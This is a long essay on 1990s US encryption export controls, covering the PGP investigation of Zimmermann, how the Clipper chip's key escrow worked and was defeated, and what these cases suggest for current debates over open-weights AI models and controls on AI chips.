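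This is good evidence that the ability to find flaws was already spreading, but not that the limit on Mythos was useless. Vidoc and Aisle knew that the software contained flaws worth finding, and Mythos did not have that information. The result also makes open models look more dangerous, since an attacker could use them in the same way. It is also relevant to agent programs, which otherwise get little attention in this dispute, because the software that coordinated the older models did part of what the newer model had done alone.

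R Street's other argument is that restrictions drive users to Chinese models. GLM-5.2 came within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price, and anyone may download it. But R Street acknowledges that China may soon limit foreign access to its best models. If that happens, the claim that equivalents exist abroad will be much weaker, although R Street treats the possibility as another reason to build open models in America. R Street is a think tank with no models or chips to sell, but its essay does not disclose who funds it.

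### Mandatory tests instead of a ban

In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), replied to the letter on July 27 that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued, as critics of encryption controls did in the 1990s, that a ban would bind only the law-abiding. In his view, a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models would have this flaw because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

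Anthropic instead wants the government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, to stop the large-scale use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones, and to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Chips suit this approach because, unlike files, they can't be copied freely, and tests suit it because they happen before any copy of a model gets out.

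Amodei accepts much of the letter but doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might let someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even with the same model. The signatories would wait for demonstrated harm, whereas Amodei wants a test to settle the matter before release. Amodei admits that testing would work only if it were global and China took part.

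Anthropic sells access to closed models, so a ban would protect it from cheaper competitors, as Amodei acknowledges. The measures it does support would also hold back its Chinese rivals. Mandatory testing could still lead to bans on particular models. Under the draft law that Anthropic sent to Congress in October, the government could block a model that posed a catastrophic risk, and open models are more likely to pose such a risk because users can strip out their safeguards. Anthropic's position would leave most open models alone but could prohibit the most capable ones.

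The main disagreements come down to these questions of fact and law:

- Will customers buy a product designed for government access if they have an alternative?
- Did the encryption controls stop determined users, ordinary users or neither?
- What did the controls cost American firms and the people left with weak encryption?
- Is publishing source code protected speech, and does the protection extend to model weights, which nobody can read as text?
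- Do model weights and agent programs spread as easily as encryption code did, or does the need for expensive chips leave governments something to control?
- When the United States applied export controls to AI models, did it contain the danger or send users elsewhere?

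## The PGP investigation

The export rules suited companies that shipped products to foreign customers. In 1993 the government began investigating whether Philip Zimmermann, a software consultant in Boulder, Colorado, had broken the rules. He had given his encryption program, PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), to two friends in the United States, and within months people on other continents were using it.

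### Why Zimmermann wrote it

Zimmermann wrote PGP's basic arithmetic routines in late 1986. That November the programmer Charlie Merritt spent most of a week in Boulder teaching him to do the calculations quickly, as Garfinkel recounts in *My Secret Life with Phil Zimmermann*. Merritt had already made public-key encryption run on an early home computer. PGP was still unfinished in early 1991, when a sentence in an anti-terrorism bill alarmed people who cared about encryption.

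*Senate Bill 266* (1991) stated "the sense of Congress" that makers of communications equipment and providers of communications services should ensure that their systems "permit the government to obtain the plain text contents" of messages when the law authorised it. A "sense of Congress" clause expresses an opinion and is not legally binding. But on April 10 Bill Murray, a security consultant to the NSA, warned readers on computer networks to "stock up on crypto gear while you can still get it".

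Zimmermann expected a binding law to follow and hurried to finish. In a 1996 court statement, *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, he said he gave PGP away so that it would spread widely before the government could make encryption illegal. He missed five mortgage payments while writing it. A week before the release, he learned of Privacy Enhanced Mail, a rival standard backed by RSA Data Security and several big companies, and briefly considered giving up. He went ahead because he thought his design protected users better than the rival, which relied on 56-bit DES. The Senate dropped the clause soon after PGP came out.

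### How PGP encrypts a message

Public-key encryption is too slow for long messages, so PGP used it only to deliver the key for a fast cipher. When Ann wrote to Ben with version 2.0 or later, her copy of the program did the following:

1. It compressed the message.
2. It picked a random 128-bit key for that message alone and encrypted the message with a fast cipher called IDEA.
3. It encrypted the 128-bit key with Ben's public key, using a method called RSA.
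4. It put the encrypted message and the encrypted key together for Ann to send.

Ben's copy used his private key to recover the 128-bit key, and then used that key to decrypt the message.

RSA depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. In a toy version, Ben multiplies two secret primes, 3 and 11, and publishes the product, 33, along with the number 7. To send him the number 4, Ann raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16. Ben raises 16 to the power of his private key, 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, Ann's original number. The private key works because 7 × 3 is one more than a multiple of (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), so anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate the key. Nobody in the 1990s knew how to factor the product in a practical amount of time when the primes were 150 digits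 long.

An ordinary personal computer could carry out all these steps by itself. To read an intercepted email, an agency had to factor Ben's public number or search for the 128-bit key, and neither was feasible. It could still seize Ben's computer or trick Ann into using a false public key. PGP 2.0 made the trick harder by letting users vouch for the keys of people they knew.

Version 1.0 did not give this protection because it used Bass-O-Matic, a fast cipher Zimmermann had invented, which Garfinkel describes as insecure. But Zimmermann had published the source code with the program, so other programmers could replace the cipher. Volunteers from several countries did so, and PGP 2.0 came out in September 1992 for several kinds of computer and in about ten foreign languages.

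### Two friends and a "US only" label

Zimmermann recalls in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001) that he sent the first version of PGP to two friends on June 5, 1991. Allan Hoeltje posted it on Peacenet, an internet provider for political activists, who could reach it from all over the world. Kelly Goen uploaded it to many bulletin boards, which were computers that people dialled into by phone, and posted it to Usenet, a system of discussion groups whose computers automatically copied new messages to one another. At Zimmermann's request, Goen labelled the Usenet message "US only". The label was only advisory and had little effect on how the message spread, but Zimmermann had thought it controlled where the message went.

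Goen expected the government to seek a court order. *The Persecution of Phil Zimmermann, American* (Warren, 1995) describes him driving around the San Francisco Bay Area with a laptop and a device that connected it to a telephone handset. He would upload copies of PGP from a pay phone for a few minutes, then hurry to another phone miles away. Warren, a magazine columnist, openly took Zimmermann's side, but he had spoken to Goen during the uploads and kept notes.

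PGP's first legal trouble came from RSA Data Security, which held the rights to license the American patent on RSA. Three MIT professors had invented RSA in 1977, and MIT owned the patent. Before releasing PGP, Zimmermann had asked Jim Bidzos, who ran the company, for a free licence. According to *Cypher Wars*, Bidzos refused because other firms had already paid for theirs. The company's lawyers then wrote to universities and online services, demanding that they remove PGP. Zimmermann promised to stop distributing it, but in March 1993 he took Garfinkel, a journalist, to a hotel room where another man supplied a copy on a floppy disk.

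Licensed versions settled most of the patent dispute. ViaCrypt, a Phoenix firm that already had a patent licence, prepared a commercial edition for November 1993. MIT later arranged a free edition for non-commercial use, in which RSA Data Security's published code replaced Zimmermann's. The patent applied only in the United States, so it had never stopped anyone abroad from using PGP, whereas the export rules were meant to prevent such use.

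### Who exported PGP?

Agents of the Customs Service, which investigates illegal exports, first visited Zimmermann on February 17, 1993. Customs told him that the case grew more serious after the State Department ruled that PGP was not exportable. By September the case had reached William Keane, a federal prosecutor in San Jose, and a grand jury. Keane's office subpoenaed ViaCrypt's records on the international distribution of PGP since June 1, 1991. In *PGP Customs investigation subpoena*, Zimmermann (1993) announced that he was the principal target. He faced up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine.

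The *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* defined an export as "sending or taking defense articles out of the United States in any manner". That plainly covers someone who posts a disk to London. It is harder to apply to PGP, which crossed the border through a chain of people:

- Zimmermann gave the program to friends inside the United States, which was legal.
- The friends put it on American computers.
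- The operators of Usenet computers ran software that copied it abroad without anyone choosing to send it.
- People in other countries downloaded it.

Zimmermann's lead lawyer, Dubois, reduced the case to two questions, "who exported PGP?" and "what is an export?" (*Dubois' correspondence*). In Reason's *Code Blues*, Danny Weitzner of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said the government's interpretation made simply posting encryption software "tantamount to exporting it". Dubois replied that no existing law established this. Either answer was awkward for the government. Treating posting as exporting would in practice stop Americans from sharing encryption with one another on an open network, even though domestic sharing was legal. But if posting did not count, anyone could avoid the licence requirement by leaving a program on a public server for foreigners to collect.

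Zimmermann's intentions also mattered. In 1995 Dubois wrote that his client had meant PGP for US citizens. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), Zimmermann wrote that he had wanted it to spread all over the world, but could not admit this during the investigation because it would have helped the prosecutor prove intent. The "US only" label is consistent with Dubois's account, and the choice of Peacenet is consistent with Zimmermann's later one.

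Warren complained that the government left larger distributors alone. By 1995 MIT was offering PGP online to anyone who answered yes to four questions, with some checks on where the request came from. Copies still got abroad, as they had when the only precaution was a label on a message. Nobody tried to prosecute MIT, perhaps because its precautions were stronger.

### The case closes without an answer

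On January 11, 1996, Keane told Dubois that the office would not prosecute Zimmermann and had closed the investigation. In the public notice, which Seiger (1996) reprinted in *Victory for Zimmermann, Fundamental Privacy Issues Remain*, the office declined to prosecute "any individuals" over the June 1991 posting and refused to give reasons. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) summarises press reports that Keane had consulted the Justice Department and other administration officials.

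Dubois could only guess why the government dropped the case. In *News Release* (1996), he suggested that Zimmermann might not have broken the law, that a judge might have ruled that posting on an American site was not an export, or that a court might have struck down the export law as unconstitutional. The government might also have wanted to avoid a public argument about private communication. The risk of an unfavourable ruling is a plausible motive even if Keane thought he could win. A defeat could have freed every other author to post encryption, whereas dropping the case left them uncertain. Keane encouraged that uncertainty by telling reporters that the law had not changed and that anyone planning to put encryption on the internet had "better check with the State Department first", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*.

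Because prosecutors never brought charges, no court decided whether Zimmermann's conduct was an export. In December 1996, the Bureau of Export Administration settled the question for later authors by classifying internet postings of encryption software as exports. Other people litigated the free-speech question.

### Six thousand pages

During the investigation, Zimmermann found a way to export PGP openly, by publishing its source code as a book. The State Department had allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which contained encryption source code, but refused to let the engineer Philip Karn export the same code on a disk. In the *Author's preface to the book* (1995), Zimmermann reasoned that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. MIT Press therefore printed the full source code of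 PGP 2.6.2 in a typeface that scanners could read, and sold it for $55.

In January 1995 the publisher asked the State Department to confirm that the book was not subject to export controls. After getting no answer, it wrote again to say it would go ahead unless it received a reply within ten days, and it published the book in March. Zimmermann heard informally that the State Department, the NSA and the Commerce Department could not agree on the book's status. By September a mathematician at the University of Bremen had enlisted his students to scan it. *new source of PGP sourcecode* (Hortmann, 1995) describes a plan to keep every intermediate file as proof that the code came from the book and not from an illegal download.

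The effort grew much larger in 1997, when PGP Inc., which Zimmermann had helped start, published the source code of PGP 5.0 in 12 volumes totalling more than 6,000 pages. Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian who ran a website for PGP users abroad, organised the scanning. Scanning software misreads some characters, and one wrong character can stop a program from working, so volunteers had to correct the results. Each took 100 pages and used error-correcting codes for each page to find the mistakes, according to Green (1997), in *Re: New PGP signatures*.

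Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008) reports that more than 70 people spent over 1,000 hours on the job. They finished the last unscanned and damaged pages at an open-air hackers' festival in the Netherlands and uploaded the program at about three in the morning. The books had appeared in mid-June, and the lawful foreign edition was ready by mid-August.

Schumacher and Teun Nijssen of Tilburg University needed far less time for PGP 5.5, scanning the books and correcting 5,000 pages in roughly 100 hours between Christmas 1997 and January 5, 1998. In *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading* (published by Camphausen, 1998), Nijssen attributed most of the improvement to the new books, which had clearer type, showed tabs and repeated spaces as visible marks, and came with a much better program for repairing scanning errors. The time per page fell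 from about ten minutes to little more than one.

Foreigners could get PGP without the books. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reports that an unlawful copy of 5.0 was already on a Dutch server while Schumacher's team was preparing the lawful one. An earlier international edition, 2.6.3i, came from MIT code that someone had exported illegally, according to the *pgp-faq*. American law forbade exporting these copies but did not forbid using them abroad. The books mainly helped people who wanted a copy with a lawful origin, and for them the export rule caused about two months' delay and a lot of proofreading.

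### What the investigation achieved

The investigation came too late to contain PGP or what people could learn from its source code. When Customs agents first visited Zimmermann, the much stronger version 2.0 had been out for five months, and foreign programmers were already working on the source code. Robert Morris, a retired NSA official, told Zimmermann in 2004 that the agency had particularly worried that the source code would teach many people to write strong encryption themselves.

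Zimmermann nevertheless spent three years under threat of prison. Lawyers donated hundreds of hours, and people around the world paid into a defence fund. In November 1994 Customs officers detained him at Dulles airport, near Washington, as he returned from a speaking tour. They questioned him without a lawyer, though he repeatedly asked for one. Dubois wrote that the officers promised similar treatment every time Zimmermann came back.

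Zimmermann believes that the case made PGP more popular. The case brought heavy press coverage, and he suggested in his 1995 book that PGP's "forbidden" flavour attracted users. But PGP was also free, and by his own account volunteers around the world were eager to work on it long before Customs began investigating. Without figures for its use before and after the investigation became public, nobody can say how much of its growth came from the publicity.

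The investigation also reached Grady Ward, who had compiled *Moby Crypto*, about nine megabytes of source code for PGP, DES and other ciphers, for a Texas publisher called Austin Code Works. An NSA employee phoned the publisher with concerns about exporting it, and in September 1993 a Customs agent served a grand jury subpoena there late in the evening. In response, Ward (1993) urged readers in *Subpoena served on Crypto* to download PGP at once and listed sites in five countries that had it. Markoff's (1993) New York Times article, *Federal Inquiry on Software Examines Privacy Programs*, reported that both publishers had been subpoenaed and gave the case a much wider audience.

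Others became more careful. Hal Finney had worked on PGP 2.0, but Zimmermann left him out of the acknowledgements in the 1995 book because American prosecutors could easily reach him. On the European tour, Zimmermann talked only about public policy, although other American cryptographers routinely discussed technical matters at foreign conferences. These people hid their work or limited what they said about it, but they did not stop writing encryption software. Anyone the case scared out of ever publishing a program would have left little evidence, so the documented examples probably understate the deterrent effect.

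## The Clipper chip: how key escrow worked and why it failed

During the PGP investigation, the Clinton administration was trying to supply strong encryption that officials could decrypt. On April 16, 1993, two months after Customs agents first visited Zimmermann, it announced a chip that would protect phone calls better than DES. Anyone could buy products that contained the chip, and two government agencies would together hold the key to every chip. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) called this a "voluntary program" to make calls more private "while meeting the legitimate needs of law enforcement".

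### A phone the police could not tap

The plan grew out of the TSD-3600D, a box AT&T announced in 1992 that fitted between a telephone's handset and its base and encrypted calls to anyone who had the same box. It used DES, so the police could not have listened in. Matt Blaze, who was a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government persuaded AT&T to replace DES with a new system from the NSA, and that AT&T recalled the DES model.

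In return, the government promised to buy the modified devices. Two months before the announcement, FBI director William Sessions sent the National Security Council a briefing. *Clipper Encryption* (Sessions, 1993) proposed that the government buy 9,000 devices at about $1,000 each. The $9 million was most likely to come from a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets.

Officials told the National Research Council that the two alternatives to this plan were to do nothing and lose many wiretaps, or to promote weak encryption and leave businesses exposed. They hoped that a strong cipher with a spare key would satisfy honest buyers and so shrink the market for products that nobody could tap.

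The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for federal agencies, adopted the system in February 1994. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) covered voice, fax and computer data sent over telephone lines, and its use was voluntary, even for federal agencies.

### One call, step by step

Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Skipjack's key has 80 bits, 24 more than a DES key, which makes for about 17 million times as many keys. The million machines that could search every DES key in 20 hours would need about 38,000 years. The system used three kinds of key, all 80 bits long:

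| Key | Where it was kept | What it encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Session key | In the two devices, for one call | The conversation |
| Unit key | In one chip, with a share at each of two agencies | A copy of the session key |
| Family key | In every chip and in the police's decrypting computer | The whole data block that carried the copy |

Suppose that Ann calls Ben and both have the AT&T device.

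1. Ann presses a button, and the two devices agree on a session key by exchanging public values, much as Ann and Ben did with the numbers 23 and 5.
2. Each chip encrypts the session key with its own unit key, adds its serial number and a checksum, and encrypts the result with the family key. This block is the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF.
3. Each device sends its LEAF to the other. The receiving chip will not decrypt anything until it has a valid one.
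4. The devices turn the voices into digital data and encrypt both sides of the conversation with the session key.

The 128-bit LEAF contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, or unit identifier, the 80-bit encrypted session key, and a 16-bit checksum. A checksum is a short number calculated from other data so that a recipient can detect a change. The copy of the session key in Ann's LEAF was there for the police. Ben's chip already had that key, and it could not have decrypted the copy without Ann's unit key.

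Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, describe how a wiretap would work. Both knew the system from inside: Dorothy Denning had reviewed Skipjack for the government, and Miles Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST. If a court let the police tap Ann's phone, they would proceed as follows:

1. The phone company sends Ann's calls to a monitoring room. A special computer there decrypts the LEAF with the family key and displays the serial number of Ann's chip.
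2. The police send that number to the two escrow agents, NIST and an office of the Treasury Department. They certify that they have legal authority for the wiretap and say when it runs out, and a government lawyer confirms the authority.
3. Officers from each agency take its share of Ann's unit key from a double-locked safe and bring it over on a floppy disk.
4. The computer combines the shares into the unit key, decrypts the session key with it, and then decrypts both Ann and Ben.
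5. When the legal authority ends, the police erase the unit key and confirm this to both agencies.

The designers wanted a later, automated version to do all this within two hours of the request.

To split a chip's 80-bit unit key between two agencies, a computer generated a random number as long as the key and compared the two bit by bit, writing 0 where they matched and 1 where they differed. One agency received the random number and the other received the result. If part of the key was 1011 and the corresponding part of the random number was 0110, the result was 1101. Comparing 0110 with 1101 in the same way gives back 1011, but neither agency could learn anything about the key from its number alone. If each agency had held half of the key instead, a thief who stole one half would have had to search for only the other 40 bits, which a student could do by 1996.

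The arrangement guarded well against a dishonest clerk at one agency. It did less to limit the police once they had a unit key, because the key stayed the same for the life of the chip. Anyone who kept a copy could decrypt all of Ann's calls, including any recorded before the court order. In the 1994 system, an officer had to remember to erase the key.

### Forty-two minutes to a false LEAF

Blaze wanted to know what stopped people from using Skipjack without sending a usable LEAF. The NSA gave him prototypes of a plug-in computer card, then called Tessera, that used the same escrow system for email and files. It also agreed to let him publish whatever he found.

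The card rejected a LEAF if Blaze changed any one of its 128 bits, and it rejected genuine LEAFs left over from earlier session keys. But a receiving chip does not have the sender's unit key, so it cannot check whether the encrypted session key inside a LEAF is the right one. It also cannot check whether the serial number is real. It can only test the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 (2^16) possible values, so about one in every 65,536 random 128-bit strings will pass as a valid LEAF.

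A cheat could have a program feed random strings to the cheat's own card until the card accepted one. In Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, each trial took 38 milliseconds, so the expected time was

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes.

The recipient's card would accept the resulting LEAF, but police who decrypted it would find a meaningless serial number and 80 random bits where the session key should have been. The recipient did not have to cooperate or even know. Blaze built a file-encryption program that ran the search in the background and otherwise worked like one that used genuine LEAFs. Sixty cards in parallel could find a false LEAF in under 45 seconds. With a 32-bit checksum, one card would have needed more than five years.

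If both people wanted to cheat, they could more easily do so by not sending a LEAF at all. The receiving computer could generate its own LEAF and feed it back to its card, which would then decrypt the message. For most ways of using the cipher, this took only a small change to the software.

The New York Times reported the discovery on its front page. NIST responded on June 2, 1994, in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It pointed out that Blaze's methods did not help anyone eavesdrop on Clipper users and that, as Blaze had written, the search took too long for a phone call (NIST cited the 28 minutes given in his draft). Denning and Smid added that AT&T's phone device gave its owner no way to test LEAFs and broke off if a valid one did not arrive quickly. These answers are correct for telephones, which were the standard's main application.

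In a fact sheet reposted in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (Ferguson, 1994), NIST also explained why the checksum was so short. Equipment makers at first opposed any checksum because they worried that a call would fail whenever a noisy line damaged the LEAF. They later accepted one if the whole LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 bits. The designers had planned 25 bits for the serial number but raised it to 32 to leave room for several chip manufacturers, which left 16 for the checksum. So the designers knew the risk and judged it acceptable for phones.

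For the computer cards, the NSA planned a counter that would pause or lock a card after too many false LEAFs. Blaze had considered this remedy and seen that an attacker could lock someone's card by injecting noise into their connection. He preferred a longer checksum, which could fit if, for example, the LEAF held only 64 bits of the session key and the police searched for the other 16.

A longer checksum would not have been enough. In 1995 Frankel and Yung, in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, reported an experiment with two real Clipper chips showing that a LEAF does not prove which chip encrypted a message. Suppose Carl has had an encrypted conversation with Ann, so he has the session key and Ann's LEAF. He can encrypt a message to an accomplice with the same session key and attach Ann's LEAF. The accomplice's chip accepts the LEAF because it is genuine. Police who tap Carl will find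 Ann's serial number and ask for her unit key. With that key they can read Carl's message, but they can also read Ann's calls, although she had nothing to do with the message.

Frankel and Yung also described a trick for two criminals working together. Both send genuine LEAFs for one key while encrypting the conversation with another. Everything looks correct to the police, except that the decrypted call is noise. The trick takes no search and works in real time, so NIST's point about telephones does not rule it out, at least for criminals who can build their own equipment around the chip. An AT&T spokesman told CyberWire Dispatch (*Jacking in from the SNAFU Port*, 1994) that users of the company's device could not access the LEAF.

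All these attacks exploit the fact that Clipper had to protect the interests of a third party, the police, who were absent when the call was set up and might not listen for months, if ever. In ordinary encryption, the two people communicating both want it to work, and each will notice if something goes wrong. With Clipper, only the chip could enforce the escrow rules until the police listened, and the user controlled everything around the chip.

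### Who bought it

Blaze does not think his paper killed Clipper, and the sales figures support him. By early 1996, almost three years after the announcement, AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its phone devices, according to the National Research Council. That total covers four models, two of which had no Clipper chip and used AT&T's own ciphers, without escrow. The model that offered only Clipper went mainly to the US government. If the government bought all 9,000 devices in the FBI's plan, it accounted for 60 to 90 percent of AT&T's total sales of the devices.

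The government seems to have had little use for its units. In *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, a note on the hardware, Blaze writes that most of them sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. No other company brought out a full product based on Clipper. AT&T did not mention the chip prominently in its sales literature, and customers had to know enough to ask.

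The Clipper chip failed partly because of its price. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* gives the initial cost of a programmed chip as $26, and a finished device cost more than $1,000. AT&T had quoted the government about the same price for a device with DES, so escrow did not make it expensive. But anyone with a computer could encrypt email with PGP for free, and software was becoming fast enough to replace special chips. Blaze argues that buyers would never have accepted a design that made encryption expensive again, even if they had trusted it.

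Clipper could not move into software because its cipher had to stay secret. If the NSA had published Skipjack, any programmer could have written a version that left out the LEAF. Escrow therefore depended on a sealed chip, which also prevented cryptographers from examining the cipher as they had examined DES for years. The government tried to make up for this by letting five outside experts study Skipjack. They reported no significant risk of a hidden weakness, though they had limited time. The NSA published the cipher in 1998, after Clipper had failed.

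The US government was willing to allow Clipper products to be exported to most customers, a real concession under the export rules of the time. But the National Research Council thought it "highly unlikely" that foreign governments would buy a phone whose keys the US government held. Foreign companies competing with American ones had much the same reason for caution.

Domestic critics mostly asked why they should trust the people who held the keys. Civil-liberties groups complained that nobody outside the government had been able to test the chip properly before its launch. The official safeguards were detailed, but they set rules for officials without giving users any rights. Frankel and Yung quote a provision in the Justice Department's procedures under which a failure to follow them would not be grounds for excluding evidence in court. Prosecutors could therefore still use a recording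 if the police had obtained the defendant's key improperly, provided that the wiretap itself was lawful.

Escrow did better where the government could order its own staff to use it. By 1995 the NSA had asked for bids on 750,000 of the computer cards, by then renamed Fortezza, for the Defense Department's messaging network. Netscape and Oracle planned to support the cards. This market was far bigger than the one for phones, but the users' employer already had a right to read their messages.

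### Could a voluntary scheme catch criminals?

Stewart Baker argued that criminals would use whatever everyone else used. His argument depended on Clipper becoming the usual way to encrypt a call, but at most 15,000 devices were sold, so it never did. In 1996, a criminal buying an AT&T device could also choose a model without escrow from the same product range.

NIST replied to Blaze that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would not bother with false LEAFs but would "most likely choose simpler alternatives", such as a different device or a second layer of encryption. This was a good defence of the checksum, but it made the government's overall position harder to justify because it admitted that Clipper would not stop anyone who gave the matter some thought.

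The FBI did not expect the voluntary scheme to be enough either. EPIC, a privacy group, obtained government files under the Freedom of Information Act and released them in August 1995. The FBI argued in these files, with the NSA's agreement, that Congress would have to prohibit encryption that the police could not read in real time. Critics who had suspected that a ban would come next now had evidence that the FBI wanted one. The files do not prove that the White House was lying when it called the programme voluntary, since the FBI could want a law that the president had not decided to seek. Lawyers at the Congressional Research Service had concluded in 1994 that the executive could not impose Clipper on private users without legislation.

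Clipper's one success was taking a DES telephone off the market before criminals or anyone else could buy it in quantity. But by early 1996 AT&T was selling phones with unescrowed ciphers again, so the gain lasted three years at most.

The police may also have lost little when Clipper failed. Criminals who gave no thought to encryption went on using ordinary phones, which the police could still tap. Clipper would have helped only if those phones had otherwise started to encrypt calls automatically. Blaze found that in 2010, a decade after the government relaxed the export rules, police encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never kept them from getting the evidence. He suggests that investigators had learned to get the unencrypted text, or the keys, from the computers at either end. The figures leave out any wiretap that the police did not attempt because they expected to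 hear nothing useful. They also predate the widespread use of encrypted messaging apps, so they cannot settle the question for later years. But they do show that the disaster the FBI predicted in the 1990s had not happened by 2010.

### From escrow to key recovery

After the phones failed to sell, the administration kept pursuing key escrow, but it changed who would hold the keys and used the export rules to encourage adoption.

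In 1995 it offered to let companies export software with 64-bit keys, instead of the usual 40, if the keys were "properly escrowed". A 64-bit key takes about 17 million times as long to find as a 40-bit one. The draft conditions of November 1995, which the National Research Council reprints, were strict:

- The encryption must not work until the user's key was with an escrow agent that the US government, or a foreign government under an agreement with it, had approved.
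- The product must work only with other products that met the same conditions.
- It must not let users encrypt a message several times over to make it stronger.
- Officials must be able to recover many keys during a wiretap without presenting their authority again each time.

The cipher no longer had to be secret, and the escrow agent no longer had to be a government agency, which removed two of the main objections to Clipper. The condition that the software work only with similar products raised a new objection, because a customer could not use it to write securely to someone who used PGP.

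Private firms proposed less intrusive designs. In one, a data recovery centre never stored anyone's keys. The user's software encrypted each session key with the centre's public key and attached the result to the message. If the police or the user's employer presented a valid request, the centre decrypted that one session key and handed it over. Another proposal, called partial key escrow, would have put 216 bits of a 256-bit key in escrow and left 40 private. Officials who obtained the escrowed part would still have had to search for the rest, which was feasible for a few suspects but would have taken a great deal of computing for a whole population.

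By the end of 1996 officials spoke of "key recovery" rather than escrow and said they were not insisting on any particular technology. This policy was behind the two-year permission for 56-bit exports. It put pressure on manufacturers, whereas Clipper had tried to attract customers. A company might build key recovery to get its export licence even if none of its customers had asked for it.

*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) examined the risks and costs that would follow from the government's requirements, whatever product met them. Eleven cryptographers and security specialists wrote it, including Whitfield Diffie, Blaze and Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA.

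Clipper shows the main risk of key escrow, which is that stolen keys could expose past calls. AT&T's device made a new session key for every call. Without escrow, it could delete that key when the call ended, so a thief who later stole the device could not decrypt earlier calls. With escrow, every recorded call included an encrypted copy of its session key, and the unit keys that could decrypt those copies stayed in two sets of safes for as long as the system ran. The FBI's 1993 briefing acknowledged that "compromise of the list could allow unauthorized access". Splitting the list in two made theft harder, but a system for the whole internet would have needed many more agents, many more keys and much faster responses to police requests.

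Supporters could fairly reply that most people in the 1990s had no encryption at all. The National Research Council agreed that a phone with escrowed encryption was safer than an ordinary phone, which anyone could tap with a pair of clips in the basement. Escrow looked bad only in comparison with encryption that had no spare key, but customers could make that comparison because such encryption was available and often free.

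The export rules had been the government's main means of pressure, and by Blaze's account key escrow ended when the government relaxed them at the end of the decade.

### A precedent for controls in AI chips?

Clipper now comes up in arguments about the chips that train and run AI models. Some supporters of export controls want these chips to report their location so that officials can detect smuggling to forbidden countries. A stronger proposal would let someone shut a chip off remotely. Opponents regard both as back doors, and Clipper is the best-known example of a back door the US government designed into a chip.

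In a fairly simple location check, a computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal had to go there and back. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer.

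Supporters can reasonably say that location checks differ from Clipper. Nobody needs to hold a key that decrypts the customer's data, so there is no collection of such keys to steal. The checker also takes part in the exchange, so it knows at once when a chip fails to answer, although it still has to find out whether the chip is in the wrong country or merely unplugged. The police took no part in a Clipper call, so a false LEAF went unnoticed until they tried to decrypt the call.

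Frankel and Yung showed that a genuine LEAF could be attached to the wrong message, and a smuggler might still try something similar by attaching a genuine answer to the wrong chip. A signature proves that the secret key is within 1,500 kilometres, but it proves where the calculations are taking place only if nobody can extract the key or separate the part that signs from the part that computes. Designers would have to prevent both before they sold the chips, because a hardware mistake, like Clipper's 16-bit checksum, is hard to correct afterwards.

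A remote shut-off is much closer to Clipper. Somebody must hold the power to send the command, and a thief who stole that power could disable many chips at once, perhaps in hospitals or banks. Splitting that power between two agencies, as Clipper's designers split the unit keys, would reduce the danger but not remove it. Foreign customers, including governments, also had reason in 1993 to refuse phones that the US government could listen to, and they are similarly unlikely to want data centres that it can switch off.

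Such customers may not be able to refuse, however. Clipper competed with free software that did the same job without escrow, but buyers can't download an advanced chip. If only a few companies can make the best chips, and the law requires all of them to include a location check, buyers will have to accept it or settle for slower chips. Clipper's commercial failure is therefore weak evidence that controls in AI chips would fail in the same way. It would become stronger evidence if foreign manufacturers began to sell comparable chips without the controls.

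## Whether the controls stopped determined users or ordinary ones

Clipper failed partly because buyers had alternatives, and critics of the export controls thought foreigners had plenty of alternatives to American software. The New Zealand lecturer Wolfe, in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, called the controls "futile, because strong encryption products are readily available overseas". This argument claims both that a determined user abroad could get strong encryption despite the controls and that the controls therefore had a negligible effect. The evidence for the first claim is good, though patchy. The second depends on what ordinary people used, and on what they would have used without the controls.

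### Eight hundred foreign products

Trusted Information Systems (TIS), an American computer security firm, began surveying encryption products in April 1993. Its staff recorded each product's maker, country and ciphers in a database, along with what it encrypted and how customers could get it. By December 1997 they had found 656 foreign products from 29 countries and 963 American products. The firm had an interest in the result. Its founder, Walker (1993), testified to Congress for both TIS and the Software Publishers Association.

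Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues updated the foreign part of the list for George Washington University in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999). They posted a call for information on newsgroups and mailing lists, including the cypherpunks' list, and read trade magazines and buyers' guides, but found most of the new products by searching the web. In three weeks they added 149 products, which brought the total to 805 from 35 countries. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104.

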